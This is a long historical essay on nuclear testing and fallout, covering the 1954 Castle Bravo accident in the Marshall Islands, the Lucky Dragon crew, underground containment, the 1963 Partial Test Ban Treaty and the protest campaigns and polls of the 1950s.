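# Fallout protest, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and the move of nuclear testing underground

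## Nuclear tests, fallout and what the 1963 treaty bans

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, often called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, is an agreement between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain that most other states have since joined. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions as long as their radioactive debris stays inside the country that sets them off. The treaty followed eighteen years of testing in the open air and about nine years of widespread public alarm over fallout, the radioactive material that comes down from the air after a nuclear explosion. For much of that time, negotiators had sought a comprehensive ban that would also cover underground explosions.

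France and China stayed outside the 1963 treaty and kept testing weapons in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land of the US National Cancer Institute, in American Scientist (2006), count 504 atmospheric explosions in total by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

### Why states test, and what they explode

Weapon designers test bombs to find out whether they work and how powerful they are, and armed forces test them to learn what a nuclear explosion does to their equipment. The first American series after the Second World War, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands in 1946, was for the armed forces and targeted a fleet of more than 90 ships in the lagoon. The next series, on nearby Enewetak, tested new bomb designs. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Containment of Underground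 Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a study for the US Congress, the United States opened a second site in the Nevada desert in 1951 because testing in the Pacific was expensive and hard to keep secure. Crews in Nevada dropped bombs from aircraft, hung them from balloons and put them on top of towers, and some tests doubled as exercises for soldiers. From 1957 American engineers also studied civilian uses of nuclear explosions, including digging canals and freeing natural gas, and in 1962 a single 104-kiloton blast moved 12 million tons of earth.

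Early bombs worked by fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium atoms. Each split releases energy and leaves, on average, two lighter, radioactive atoms. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb, gets much of its energy from fusion, in which atoms of deuterium and tritium (heavy forms of hydrogen) combine into larger ones. A fission explosion is needed to start the fusion, so a hydrogen bomb produces fission debris too. In the 1950s the American laboratories tried to reduce fallout by lowering the share of energy that came from fission, but only exploding the bombs underground offered any hope of eliminating it.

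The yield of an explosion is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tons of TNT). TNT is a rather imprecise unit because most measured values for its energy lie between 900 and 1,100 calories per gram, and "ton" can mean three different weights. Scientists on the wartime bomb project therefore defined the kiloton as 10¹² calories, the energy a thousand metric tons of TNT would release at 1,000 calories per gram.

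The first nuclear test, Trinity, had a yield of about 21 kilotons. In 1952 the United States exploded the first hydrogen device. Its yield was 10,400 kilotons (10.4 megatons), nearly 500 times that of Trinity. Two weeks later the United States tested its largest fission bomb, which yielded 500 kilotons. The five countries' atmospheric tests had a total yield of about 440 megatons, much of it from a few very large hydrogen bombs.

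### How fallout forms and travels

A nuclear explosion leaves fragments of split atoms, some bomb fuel that did not split, and other materials that have become radioactive by absorbing neutrons. Inside the fireball all of this is vapour. The fireball rises, drawing up soil or water, then cools and spreads. The vapour condenses into microscopic particles, which the wind carries away.

The amount of fallout that lands nearby depends heavily on the height of the explosion. A fireball that touches the ground lifts earth into the air, and the radioactive material ends up on grains heavy enough to fall quickly. Particles that rise only as far as the stem of the mushroom cloud return to the ground within minutes, close to the centre of the explosion, according to the general survey *The Effects of Nuclear War*. A bomb that explodes high in the air lifts far less earth, so its debris stays in very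 fine particles that travel far and land thinly over a wide area. The US bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki exploded at such heights and produced minimal fallout. Heat and blast caused most of the injuries there.

The American Scientist article defines "local" fallout as landing within 50 to 500 kilometres of the explosion, "regional" fallout between 500 and 3,000 kilometres, and "global" fallout beyond that. These boundaries are conventions, and the pattern of fallout is patchy. Winds at different altitudes blow in different directions and pull the cloud apart. Debris from a 43-kiloton Nevada test in April 1953 crossed the United States on separate tracks at different heights. Rain can also wash concentrated fallout out of the cloud far from the test site. The largest explosions push material into the stratosphere, 10 kilometres up or more, where it can remain for years before settling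 fairly evenly around the world, so even countries that had never tested a weapon and were far from any test site received fallout.

Radioactive decay changes the makeup of fallout as it travels. Half of any quantity of iodine-131 decays in about eight days, its half-life, and all but a thousandth in eighty. It is dangerous where the cloud passes within days or weeks of the test, but hardly any of it survives a long stay in the stratosphere. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years, so most of it remains when the fallout lands, and it builds up in soil from one test series to the next.

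Fallout particles on the ground give off gamma rays, which expose people near a test to some radiation from outside the body. Fallout enters the body mainly through food. Particles settle on leaves, roots absorb them from the soil, and grazing animals pass them on in meat and milk. Milk was the largest single source of iodine-131 from weapons tests for people in the United States. The thyroid, a gland in the neck that needs iodine, collects both the radioactive and ordinary forms. Children were especially exposed because nearly all of them drank milk, and nursing mothers could pass the iodine on to their babies.

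Strontium-90 follows a similar route, but the body builds it into bones and teeth because it chemically resembles calcium. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the large hydrogen bomb tests left strontium-90 in the bones of everyone on Earth. The amounts were small, and scientists argued for years about how much harm they did.

### What a contained underground test is

A contained underground test is an explosion buried deep enough and sealed well enough that its radioactive material does not reach the air. The first American underground test, in July 1957, was not contained. It took place at the bottom of an open hole 499 feet (about 150 metres) deep and vented into the air, although 90 per cent of the fission products stayed below ground. Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion two months later, was the first meant to stay completely underground. Its designers wanted to know whether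 they could hold the radioactivity in and still get the measurements they needed, and they managed both.

At first it was unclear why the rock held. Early explanations were little more than a "mystical magical membrane", and a proper theory took more than a decade of further tests. The study's chapter *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* describes the sequence. Within thousandths of a second, the explosion vaporises the rock around it and makes a cavity full of high-pressure gas, mostly steam. The gas pushes the surrounding rock outward until the pressure is too low to push it further. The rock, which need not be especially strong, then springs back and locks around the cavity, much as the stones of an arch press against one another. This squeezes cracks shut and stops new ones from opening. Pores in the rock soak up gas that leaks out, and plugs in the shaft keep it from escaping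 up the hole. Later the roof of the cavity usually falls in, and the cold rubble condenses the steam.

The depth has to grow with the yield, though slowly. By the late 1980s American practice roughly followed the formula

depth in feet = 400 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3)

with a minimum of 600 feet. For a 150-kiloton explosion this gives about 2,100 feet, or 650 metres. Because of the cube root, a bomb eight times as powerful needs a hole only twice as deep. An earlier version of the rule used 300 in place of 400. When the testers tried exactly that depth in October 1958, in a shot called Blanca, radioactive material broke through to the surface.

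Many of the underground tests of 1961 to 1963 vented, meaning that radioactive gas or particles escaped into the air. Containment later became much better. All the American underground tests from 1971 to 1988 together released about 54,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity), whereas a single one-kiloton explosion above ground releases about 10 million.

Designers could still collect data on their bombs after testing moved underground. Cables carry readings from the device to recording trailers on the surface, and crews later drill into the solidified melt for samples that show how well the bomb performed. Equipment tests take place in tunnels big enough to hold a full-size satellite in a vacuum chamber. These tests are slow and expensive because a tunnel can take a year to mine.

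### What the treaty says

The treaty, which the US National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* gives in full, has a preamble and five articles. In the preamble, the three governments name general disarmament as their principal aim. They also say they seek to end all nuclear test explosions "for all time" and want to stop radioactive contamination of the environment.

Article I contains the ban. Wherever it has control, each party must neither conduct nor allow a weapon test or "any other nuclear explosion" in any of three environments:

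- the atmosphere;
- the space beyond it, including outer space;
- under water, in territorial waters as well as on the high seas.

The ban on "any other nuclear explosion" covers peaceful explosions, such as those for digging canals. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, an official history of the negotiations, quotes Acting Secretary of State George Ball's explanation to President Kennedy that, without additional controls, it would be difficult to tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test. The same treaty article forbids a party to encourage or take part in the banned explosions anywhere, so a party may not help a country outside the treaty test in the atmosphere.

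The treaty restricts underground explosions only through a rule about debris. A party may not carry out an explosion in any other environment if it causes "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits of the State" responsible. The article sets no minimum amount. Read literally, it prohibits an explosion that sends even a trace of debris over a border, but allows heavy venting that stays within the country. The treaty does not limit the number or yield of underground tests, or the building of weapons. A further sentence provides that the debris rule does not prejudice a later treaty banning all tests, including underground ones.

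None of the treaty's five articles provides for inspection or sets up a body to investigate suspected breaches, so each government has to rely on its own instruments to watch the others. Both sides thought those instruments adequate for the three banned environments. They had never agreed on how many on-site inspections (visits by foreign or international inspectors to the site of a suspicious event) a ban on underground tests would require.

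Under Article II, any party may propose an amendment, and if a third of the parties request a conference to consider it, the three original parties (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) must call one. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all three original parties, so each of the three has a veto. Article III opens the treaty to every state. Under Article IV, the treaty lasts indefinitely, but a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. Article V makes the English and Russian texts equally authentic.

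### From the first test to the treaty

The U.S. Department of State dates the effort to reach a test ban from 1955 and puts its length at eight years. The main events from 1945 onwards were these:

- **July 1945:** The United States explodes Trinity in New Mexico, and in August drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- **1949:** The Soviet Union carries out its first test, in Kazakhstan. Britain follows in 1952.
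- **November 1952 and August 1953:** The United States and then the Soviet Union explode their first hydrogen devices.
- **March 1954:** The American Bravo test at Bikini contaminates Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.
- **May 1955:** Talks on a test ban begin in a United Nations subcommittee.
- **November 1958:** The three nuclear powers begin a moratorium, a pause in testing without a binding treaty.
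- **February 1960:** France tests its first bomb.
- **September 1961:** The Soviet Union resumes testing, and the United States does so two weeks later.
- **15 to 25 July 1963:** Negotiators in Moscow agree on the text of a partial ban.
- **5 August 1963:** The American, Soviet and British foreign ministers sign it.
- **24 September 1963:** The US Senate approves the treaty by 80 votes to 19.
- **10 October 1963:** The treaty enters into force.

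The dates are not seriously disputed, but historians disagree about why the treaty was signed. Some credit public protest, while others think the governments had strategic reasons of their own. Accounts also differ on whether underground tests stayed exempt because nobody could reliably detect them or because the nuclear powers wanted to go on testing. Assessments of the treaty range from calling it a real gain for public health and arms control to saying it calmed the public while the arms race continued underground. More recently, people have asked whether restrictions on artificial intelligence would similarly curb what the public can see and leave development to continue out of sight.

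## The 1954 Bravo test and the contamination of the Lucky Dragon

At 6.45 on the morning of 1 March 1954, an American task force set off a hydrogen device code-named Bravo on the reef of Bikini Atoll. It was the largest American nuclear test and, according to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), the only one that did immediate harm to civilians. Thomas Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the device, and Byron Ristvet at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that published their report. They used the task force's records, and veterans of the operation commented on their drafts. Their defence of the task force therefore needs some caution, while their criticisms carry more weight.

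### The yield

The planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged the fuel, lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which breaks up when a neutron hits it and supplies tritium for fusion. The designers assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would take no part. But very fast neutrons in the explosion broke it up too, producing more tritium and so more fusion, which released more neutrons to split the uranium around the fuel. *Castle Bravo*, a short account from Brookings, also attributes the extra yield to the designers' failure to see how much the fuel would contribute. However, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, exactly how and why they miscalculated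 is still secret, so the lithium explanation may be incomplete.

Kunkle and Ristvet found that Los Alamos had told the task force on 18 February that Bravo's yield could be as high as it turned out to be, although it thought a much lower figure more likely. They also argue that the atolls to the east would have received fallout even at the expected yield. Eight weeks later, a 7-megaton test called Union sent up a cloud nearly as high as Bravo's. Union left only about a fiftieth as much radiation on Rongelap, the worst-hit inhabited atoll, but the testers had put it on a barge in deep water, whereas Bravo stood on coral.

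### The reef and the cloud

The fireball pulverised about ten million tons of coral, coated it with fission products and drew it into the sky. Coral is close to the worst material for fallout because, as the historian Wellerstein (2016) explains in *Restricted data*, it breaks apart easily but into pieces big enough to fall back quickly, while they are still highly radioactive.

The largest nuclear explosion, a 50-megaton Soviet test in October 1961, had far milder consequences on the ground. Its fireball never touched the surface, and only 3 per cent of its energy, or 1.5 megatons, came from fission. Bravo's fission yield was about 9 megatons, based on the yields in *Radiation Doses and Cancer Risks in the Marshall Islands* (Simon, Bouville and colleagues, 2010). Bravo therefore produced roughly six times as much fission debris with less than a third of the total yield.

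The planners knew that a surface burst would contaminate Bikini. They thought the inhabited atolls were safe, largely because of the first hydrogen test, Mike, in 1952. They could account for only about 5 per cent of Mike's debris, and many of them concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere. Wellerstein's simpler explanation is that it blew out over open sea, while the monitoring stations were on islands. Some planners doubted that the debris had stayed in the stratosphere, but they reckoned that particles from such a height would take more than 12 hours to land and would by then be too weakly radioactive to matter. Tight budgets also encouraged the planners to avoid evacuations. The task force had taken the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, away by ship before Mike, but it moved nobody before Bravo.

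For its fallout forecast, the task force assumed the debris would come from a column 24 kilometres wide that reached the base of the stratosphere. Ten minutes after the explosion, the top of the actual cloud was 120 kilometres across and still spreading, and heavy grains were falling from it. Some of the grains that landed on Rongelap were half a millimetre in diameter.

### The official explanation: a shift in the wind

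Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), gave the public a different cause. The AEC built and tested American nuclear weapons and also judged the safety of the tests. On 31 March Strauss told reporters that the wind had "failed to follow the predictions" and shifted south, putting the islands in the path of the fallout.

The task force's leaders did not believe this. In a memorandum of 12 April, its commander, General Percy Clarkson, and its scientific director, Alvin Graves, put the forecast error for the important upper winds at about 10 degrees, which was normal. The weather officers complained that Strauss had made them look bad. Kunkle and Ristvet agree with the officers. Some of the lower winds did turn towards Rongelap, but debris at that level soon sank into the trade winds, which carried it back west to Bikini. The fallout on Rongelap came from the top of the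 cloud. When Kunkle and Ristvet redraw the task force's forecast with a cloud of the right width, Rongelap and its neighbour Rongerik both fall inside the dangerous area. After a later test in the series, crews sampled the open ocean and mapped a broad fallout pattern, which supports their account because a wide, high cloud would produce such a pattern.

Simon and colleagues still attribute the fallout to "unexpected wind shear conditions". Wind may have contributed, since the reconstruction that Kunkle and Ristvet prefer places the inhabited atolls at the very edge of the fallout. A 10-degree error in wind direction amounts to about 30 kilometres at Rongelap's distance, perhaps enough to have raised the dose there. But a perfect wind forecast would not have corrected the planners' mistake about the cloud.

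Critics of the test have charged that the commanders saw the wind blowing towards Rongelap and fired anyway. The most pessimistic forecast at the midnight briefing did show winds towards Rongelap. The officers judged such winds too slow to carry significant fallout that far, though they moved their own smaller ships from about 50 kilometres from the explosion to about 80. They had specifically considered the risk to Rongelap and badly underestimated it, which is not the same as exposing the islanders on purpose.

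### Two days on Rongelap

Later that morning, ash began to fall on Rongelap, about 180 kilometres from the explosion. The schoolteacher, Billiet Edmond, went outside with his pupils and watched a powder settle on the ground and slowly whiten the leaves of the coconut trees. Nobody had told the islanders what to do about fallout. Jabwe, the local health practitioner, closed the wells and cisterns on his own initiative.

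On Rongerik, farther east, 28 American servicemen ran a weather station with an automatic radiation recorder. By 2.50 p.m. its pen had gone off the scale. The news reached the command ship at about 4 p.m., but officers there doubted it, because these instruments often broke down and an aircraft due to pass Rongerik had reported clean air. The aircraft had flown a different route. That evening the command asked for two survey flights over the atolls, but both requests sat in the ship's radio room for about 12 hours. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that by 9 p.m. the command had enough information to work out that Rongelap needed evacuating.

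The next morning a radiation monitor, Captain Louis Chrestensen, flew to Rongerik and began to evacuate the servicemen without waiting for orders. All 28 had left by late afternoon. The people of Rongelap waited another night because the destroyer that was to fetch them was several hours away. The last of them boarded at about 11.30 on 3 March, some 53 hours after the explosion.

What the delay cost depends on how quickly fallout weakens. By a common rule of thumb, the dose rate drops tenfold for each sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. As a formula:

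dose rate after t hours = R × t^(−1.2)

Here R is the rate one hour after the explosion, and 7^1.2 is about 10. On the evening of 2 March, about 36 hours after the explosion, a monitor measured 1.4 roentgens an hour in Rongelap's village. (The roentgen is a unit of exposure to gamma rays, and the task force's normal limit for its own people was 3.9 roentgens for the whole operation.) By the rule, the rate would have been ten times higher, or 14 roentgens an hour, at a seventh of that time, about 5 hours after the explosion and roughly when the ash was arriving. At seven times 36 hours, or ten and a half days, it would have fallen to 0.14 roentgens an hour.

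Adding up the rate hour by hour gives an estimate of the dose to someone in the open:

| Hours after the explosion | End of the period | Dose in roentgens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 12 | Evening of 1 March | about 60 |
| 12 to 29 | Late morning of 2 March, as the evacuation of Rongerik begins | about 50 |
| 29 to 53 | Late morning of 3 March, when the last islanders leave Rongelap | about 30 |

The total of 140 roentgens is close to the task force's own estimate of 130. It is too high because it was calculated as if all the ash had landed by the fifth hour, when ash kept falling for about 12 hours more. Even so, most of the dose came early. Leaving a day sooner would have spared the islanders about 30 roentgens, nearly eight times the limit for task force personnel. They would have had to leave before the test to avoid most of the exposure.

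### The islanders' doses and later health

The task force evacuated 236 islanders. Of these, 64 were on Rongelap and 18 were on a fishing trip to nearby Ailinginae, where they received about 80 roentgens. The other 154 lived on Utirik, farther east, where the dose was about 17 roentgens and doctors found no signs of acute illness. About 400 people lived on a fourth inhabited atoll, Ailuk. Officers expected a lifetime dose there of a little under 20 roentgens, several times the limit for task force personnel, but decided not to evacuate them, although two destroyers were available. Kunkle and Ristvet put the number of overexposed people at about 665, which matches the combined number of evacuees, servicemen and people on Ailuk.

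Many of the Rongelap evacuees felt sick, and some had itching, burning skin and eyes. Two to four weeks later they developed burns where ash had lain on bare skin, worst on the tops of the feet. Some lost hair, and their blood counts fell before recovering in April.

These dose figures cover only radiation from outside the body. The islanders also swallowed radioactive iodine, which collected in the thyroid. Simon and colleagues estimate the resulting thyroid dose at about 7.6 grays for adults on Rongelap and 0.76 for adults on Utirik. (The gray measures the energy that tissue absorbs, and one gray corresponds to roughly 100 roentgens of gamma rays.) Young children on Rongelap received about three times the adult dose. The same researchers project about 170 cancers from all the Marshall Islands tests among more than 25,000 people, in addition to some 10,600 that would have occurred anyway.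 They used a model because the islands have no reliable cancer records from the decades after the tests. *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing* (Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues, 2007) reports 30 thyroid cancers diagnosed among 3,709 people born before Bravo, about 60 per cent of those still alive. The count alone does not show how many the fallout caused. Kunkle and Ristvet dispute some of the claims about thyroid disease, but they consider it "clear beyond doubt" that the Rongelap evacuees, especially the children, suffered medically.

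The people of Utirik went home in June 1954. The doctors advised that the Rongelap group receive no further radiation for at least 12 years, but officials let them return in 1957, when gamma radiation on the island was still about eight times the normal background level. Worry about the remaining contamination grew, and in 1985 more than 300 people left Rongelap on a Greenpeace ship.

### Project 4.1 and the petition to the United Nations

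The team that treated the evacuees also studied them. On 5 March, two days after the evacuation of Rongelap, a military official proposed a study of their exposure, and three days later the task force set it up as Project 4.1, under the navy doctor Eugene Cronkite. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) includes the secret directive for the project. The head of the health division at Los Alamos wrote of "unusually good results on humans at Rongelap". Brookhaven National Laboratory later took over the examinations and continued them for decades. Kunkle and Ristvet accept that this naturally left some islanders feeling like guinea pigs.

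Some Marshallese, including the politician Tony de Brum, have accused the United States of exposing them deliberately. De Brum pointed to a list of experiments dated November 1953 that includes Project 4.1, the medical study of the exposed islanders. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, a clerk added that entry to the old list after the test, when the task force recorded its changes of April 1954. Other planning documents from before the test contain no medical study except an early proposal, also numbered 4.1, to expose mice to neutrons, which the planners had dropped by April 1953. Wellerstein, who criticizes the test as a whole much more harshly, also finds no real evidence that the exposure was deliberate.

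On 20 April 1954 Marshallese representatives petitioned the United Nations, under whose trusteeship system the United States governed the islands. They asked for an end to the tests or, failing that, for precautions, safety instruction and compensation, and they stressed that land was the basis of their people's life. The United States called these suggestions "eminently reasonable", but defended the tests as serving peace and security and saw no medical reason to expect lasting effects on the islanders' health. The National Security Archive dates the first compensation for victims of the fallout to the mid-1960s.

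### The Lucky Dragon

The *Daigo Fukuryu Maru*, or *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, was a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23. On the morning of the test it was fishing nearly 140 kilometres east of the explosion, outside the "danger area" the United States had declared around the test site. The National Security Archive places the boat 14 miles (23 kilometres) beyond the boundary, while Kunkle and Ristvet place it about 25 miles (40 kilometres) beyond. American aircraft had searched the area by radar before the test but did not detect the boat. Ash fell on the deck and the men. Most of it soon washed into the sea, but the boat was still measurably radioactive when it reached its home port of Yaizu on 14 March.

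Merril Eisenbud, who directed the AEC's Health and Safety Laboratory, flew to Tokyo to investigate. He noted estimates of about 70 roentgens for the crew, but thought the true dose could be from twice to a hundred times as high. Later research put the dose at 290 roentgens.

The story broke in the world's press on 16 March. The boat's catch was radioactive, and people soon became alarmed about tuna in general. Tamaki Uemura, president of Japan's Young Women's Christian Association, wrote to President Eisenhower's wife to protest at the American response and reminded her that fish was a staple of the Japanese diet. In July a cannery on the American west coast found three radioactive tuna among its imports from Japan. The State Department kept the discovery quiet and did not even tell its embassy in Tokyo.

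American and Japanese doctors quarrelled over how to treat the sick crew. The Americans thought careful monitoring and supportive care would be enough, while the Japanese treated the men aggressively, with many transfusions. American specialists had little access to the patients, who feared becoming "experimental material". For security reasons, the Americans would not reveal what the ash contained.

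Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died on 23 September 1954. American doctors blamed his treatment, saying that he had received at least 73 transfusions of blood and plasma and had died of complications from a blood infection. Two-thirds of the crew caught hepatitis, which can spread through transfused blood. The National Security Archive attributes his death to liver ailments that the radiation may have worsened. The American doctors were not neutral, and the AEC's medical staff had warned in May that it was "unwise to assume" that all the men would recover. An infection from the transfusions may well have killed him, but the test would still bear much of the responsibility, since he was in hospital only because of the fallout.

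The American government gave Kuboyama's widow one million yen, worth about $2,800 at the time. In January 1955 it paid Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and other tests. Japan's prime minister had earlier nearly asked for $4.2 million, but his foreign ministry argued for claiming only $1 million.

### How the secret came out

Before the test, the Eisenhower administration had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific in 1954, and it tried to keep the words "hydrogen" and "thermonuclear" out of public discussion. The AEC at first planned to say nothing about the evacuation unless forced to, but Graves objected that this would look "furtive". The AEC issued its first press statement on the accident on 11 March, and both Eisenbud and the task force found it unsatisfactory.

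Three days later the boat was in port, where American secrecy rules did not apply. Japan had no such rules, and its scientists published what they found in the ash, including uranium-237. This isotope forms when very fast neutrons strike ordinary uranium, so its presence was a clue to how the bomb worked.

American officials also looked for a communist plot. Strauss suggested to Eisenhower's press secretary that the boat was probably a "Red spy ship", and the embassy in Tokyo asked about the crew's politics and whether they listened to communist radio. Japan's foreign ministry found no communist connections.

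The danger area also weakened the American case. Its purpose was to keep foreign observers from learning the yields of the bombs, though many people thought it marked the zone of possible fallout. The task force's own safety plans allowed for harmful fallout up to 800 kilometres downwind, far beyond the boundary. After the accident, the American Pacific command enlarged the area from 57,000 to 570,000 square miles (about 1.5 million square kilometres), which closed much more of the ocean to Japanese boats.

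Strauss meant his press conference of 31 March to reassure the public. He blamed the wind, but when asked how powerful a hydrogen bomb could be, he said it could be "large enough to take out a city", and added that he meant any city. This frightened people well beyond Japan. Within weeks the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing, and a petition against the bomb was gathering signatures in Japan.

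## The view that public protest brought about the treaty

Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, makes the fullest case that protest forced governments to act. His *Why Today's Peace Activists Should Not Be Discouraged* (2008) argues that public pressure stopped American, Soviet and British testing in 1958 and eventually produced the 1963 treaty. In *The Power of Protest* (2004), he calls the campaign "a potent political force". Much of his evidence comes from American officials who wanted to continue testing but told one another privately that public opinion was making it very difficult. Wittner openly sympathises with the campaigners, and he wrote the 2008 article to encourage opponents of the Iraq war. Declassified American records nevertheless support much of what he writes about Washington, though his case is much weaker for Moscow.

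### From Nehru's appeal to the Easter marches

On 2 April 1954, a month after Bravo, Nehru asked the nuclear powers for a "standstill agreement" on testing as a first step towards disarmament. By mid-April the American secretary of defense had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for their opinion of a moratorium, and they replied on 30 April in *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1954). In May the National Security Council, the president's main committee on defence and foreign policy, considered the question. Eisenhower told the council that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians on the spot. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, quotes him as saying, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

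His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted the credit for a moratorium without giving up much testing. According to the National Security Council's minutes for 27 May, *Proposal for an International Moratorium on Future Tests of Nuclear Weapons*, Dulles had assumed that the United States would stay free to test weapons of up to 100 kilotons, but the Soviet Union might respond with a lower limit or a ban on all tests and get the credit instead. He also doubted that American instruments could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough to police a limit. The Defense Department opposed any moratorium, and the council eventually rejected Nehru's proposal as impractical. The president had noticed world opinion within three months of Bravo, but so far he treated it as a publicity problem.

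In Japan the petition drive gained momentum among women in the Suginami district of Tokyo, who were worried about contaminated tuna. By August 1955 more than 30 million people had signed, over a third of the population. That month campaigners held a world conference in Hiroshima against nuclear weapons, which led to a permanent national council.

Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic presidential candidate, made nuclear testing an issue in American party politics in 1956. Time's *The H-Bomb Argument*, a hostile report on his campaign, noted that in April he had seemed to want the United States to stop testing on its own, but by autumn was asking for a mutual promise. The Soviet delegate at the United Nations quickly said his country was ready for such a deal, which is unlikely to have helped Stevenson. He lost heavily. During the campaign, however, Eisenhower ordered a study of a test ban, citing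 growing public concern about radiation. Other officials opposed a ban, and nothing came of the study.

The following year scientists and religious figures took the lead. In April 1957 Albert Schweitzer, the missionary doctor and Nobel peace laureate, warned of the dangers of fallout in an appeal broadcast from Oslo, and Pope Pius XII endorsed his campaign. In May the chemist Linus Pauling began a petition for an international agreement to stop testing. More than 9,000 scientists from 43 countries signed it, 219 of them Soviet, and he presented it to the United Nations in January 1958. Pauling also predicted that the tests already held would cause a million early deaths and serious birth defects in 200,000 children. Wittner repeats these figures in a 2023 essay for Foreign Policy In Focus, *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*. Other scientists fiercely disputed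 such estimates, because nobody knew how much harm very low doses did.

Permanent organisations soon followed. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament began in Britain in February 1958, and that Easter protesters marched some 50 miles (80 kilometres) from London to the atomic weapons centre at Aldermaston. West Germans formed a movement called the Fight Against Atomic Death. A few pacifists tried to sail small boats into the Pacific test zone.

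Time's *How Sane the SANE?* covered the protest movement with open dislike. It described Pauling as a longtime supporter of communist fronts, a kind of smear common at the time. It also observed that protests commonly preceded American tests but rarely Soviet ones, which was largely fair, since Soviet citizens could not organise against their own government. This is a difficulty for Wittner's argument, because a movement free to act on only one side of the Cold War cannot easily account for decisions on both.

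### The Baby Tooth Survey

Most people could not see or feel fallout, but scientists could measure strontium-90 in the body. In 1958 the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis, began collecting children's milk teeth with the help of the city's two university dental schools. The biologist Barry Commoner helped found the group, and the physician Louise Reiss directed the survey.

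The method relied on how teeth grow. The crowns of baby teeth form before birth and during roughly the first year of life, and strontium-90 from food enters them along with calcium. The teeth take up very little more afterwards, so a tooth that falls out at six or seven preserves a record of what the mother ate during pregnancy and what the child was fed as a baby. Earlier studies had used bones from dead bodies, which were much harder to obtain in large numbers.

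Parents posted the teeth with a card giving the child's date of birth, where the mother had lived while pregnant, where the child had spent its first year, and whether it had been breast-fed or bottle-fed. In return the child received a badge. A single tooth contained too little strontium-90 to measure reliably, so the laboratory sorted the teeth by type and the child's year of birth and analysed them in batches. Families had sent in about 300,000 teeth by the time the collection ended in 1970.

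Reiss published the first results in the journal *Science* in November 1961. Among children born in the early 1950s, those born later had more strontium-90 in their teeth. Later analyses found about fifty times as much in children born around 1963 as in those born before the large tests began.

The survey measured exposure and could not show whether the strontium had made anyone ill. It was also slow, because the teeth that children lost in 1961 had formed in about 1954. The effect of the heavy testing of 1961 and 1962 therefore did not appear in the results until well after the treaty. The survey's political influence probably came as much from collecting the teeth as from analyzing them, since the collection gave tens of thousands of families a personal reason to think about fallout.

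### What the pollsters asked

Histories of the campaign often report that American support for a test ban tripled, from about 20 per cent in 1954 to 63 per cent in 1957. The increase looks less impressive given the wording of the questions. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, an alliance of arms control groups, lists two of Gallup's questions from the height of the campaign.

In April 1957 Gallup asked whether the US should agree to stop testing nuclear weapons if "all other nations, including Russia, agree to stop making any more tests". Sixty-four per cent said it should, and 28 per cent said it should not. In April 1958 Gallup asked simply whether the country "should stop making tests with nuclear weapons and H-bombs". This time 28 per cent said yes and 60 per cent said no.

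Some people may have changed their minds between the two polls. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and many Americans feared falling behind. But support more than halved in a year when the movement was growing quickly, most likely because the second question did not mention a Russian promise. If Gallup's 1954 question also did not mention the Russians, the right comparison is between 20 per cent and 28 per cent. In August 1963, when Gallup asked about an actual agreement with Russia, 61 per cent wanted the Senate to approve it and 18 per cent did not.

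Most Americans, then, favoured stopping tests only if the Soviet Union stopped too. This made it safe for a president to negotiate a halt but put him under little pressure to accept poor terms.

Opposition was stronger abroad. In Wittner's figures for 1957 and 1958, 89 per cent of Japanese favoured a worldwide ban on testing and making nuclear weapons, and 76 per cent of Britons favoured an agreement to end tests. In New Delhi, 90 per cent thought the United States should stop testing unilaterally. Majorities in eight other countries, from 55 per cent in Brazil to 76 per cent in Norway, considered hydrogen bomb tests harmful to future generations. These questions also differ, and believing that tests do harm is not quite the same as wanting them banned. But several of the countries were American allies, and their opinion mattered a great deal in Washington.

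### Strauss, Teller and the "clean" bomb

The leading defenders of testing were Strauss, the AEC's chairman, and Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. They argued that the doses from fallout were too small to matter much and that a halt would let the Soviet Union catch up. Early in 1956 Strauss told Eisenhower that stopping tests would mean stopping weapons development, and that such talk "plays into the hands of the Soviets". In *The H-Bomb Argument*, *Time* challenged Stevenson with an estimate by Willard Libby, a scientist on the AEC. Libby reckoned that if testing continued indefinitely at the same rate, strontium-90 in people might reach only 6.4 per cent of the maximum permissible concentration.

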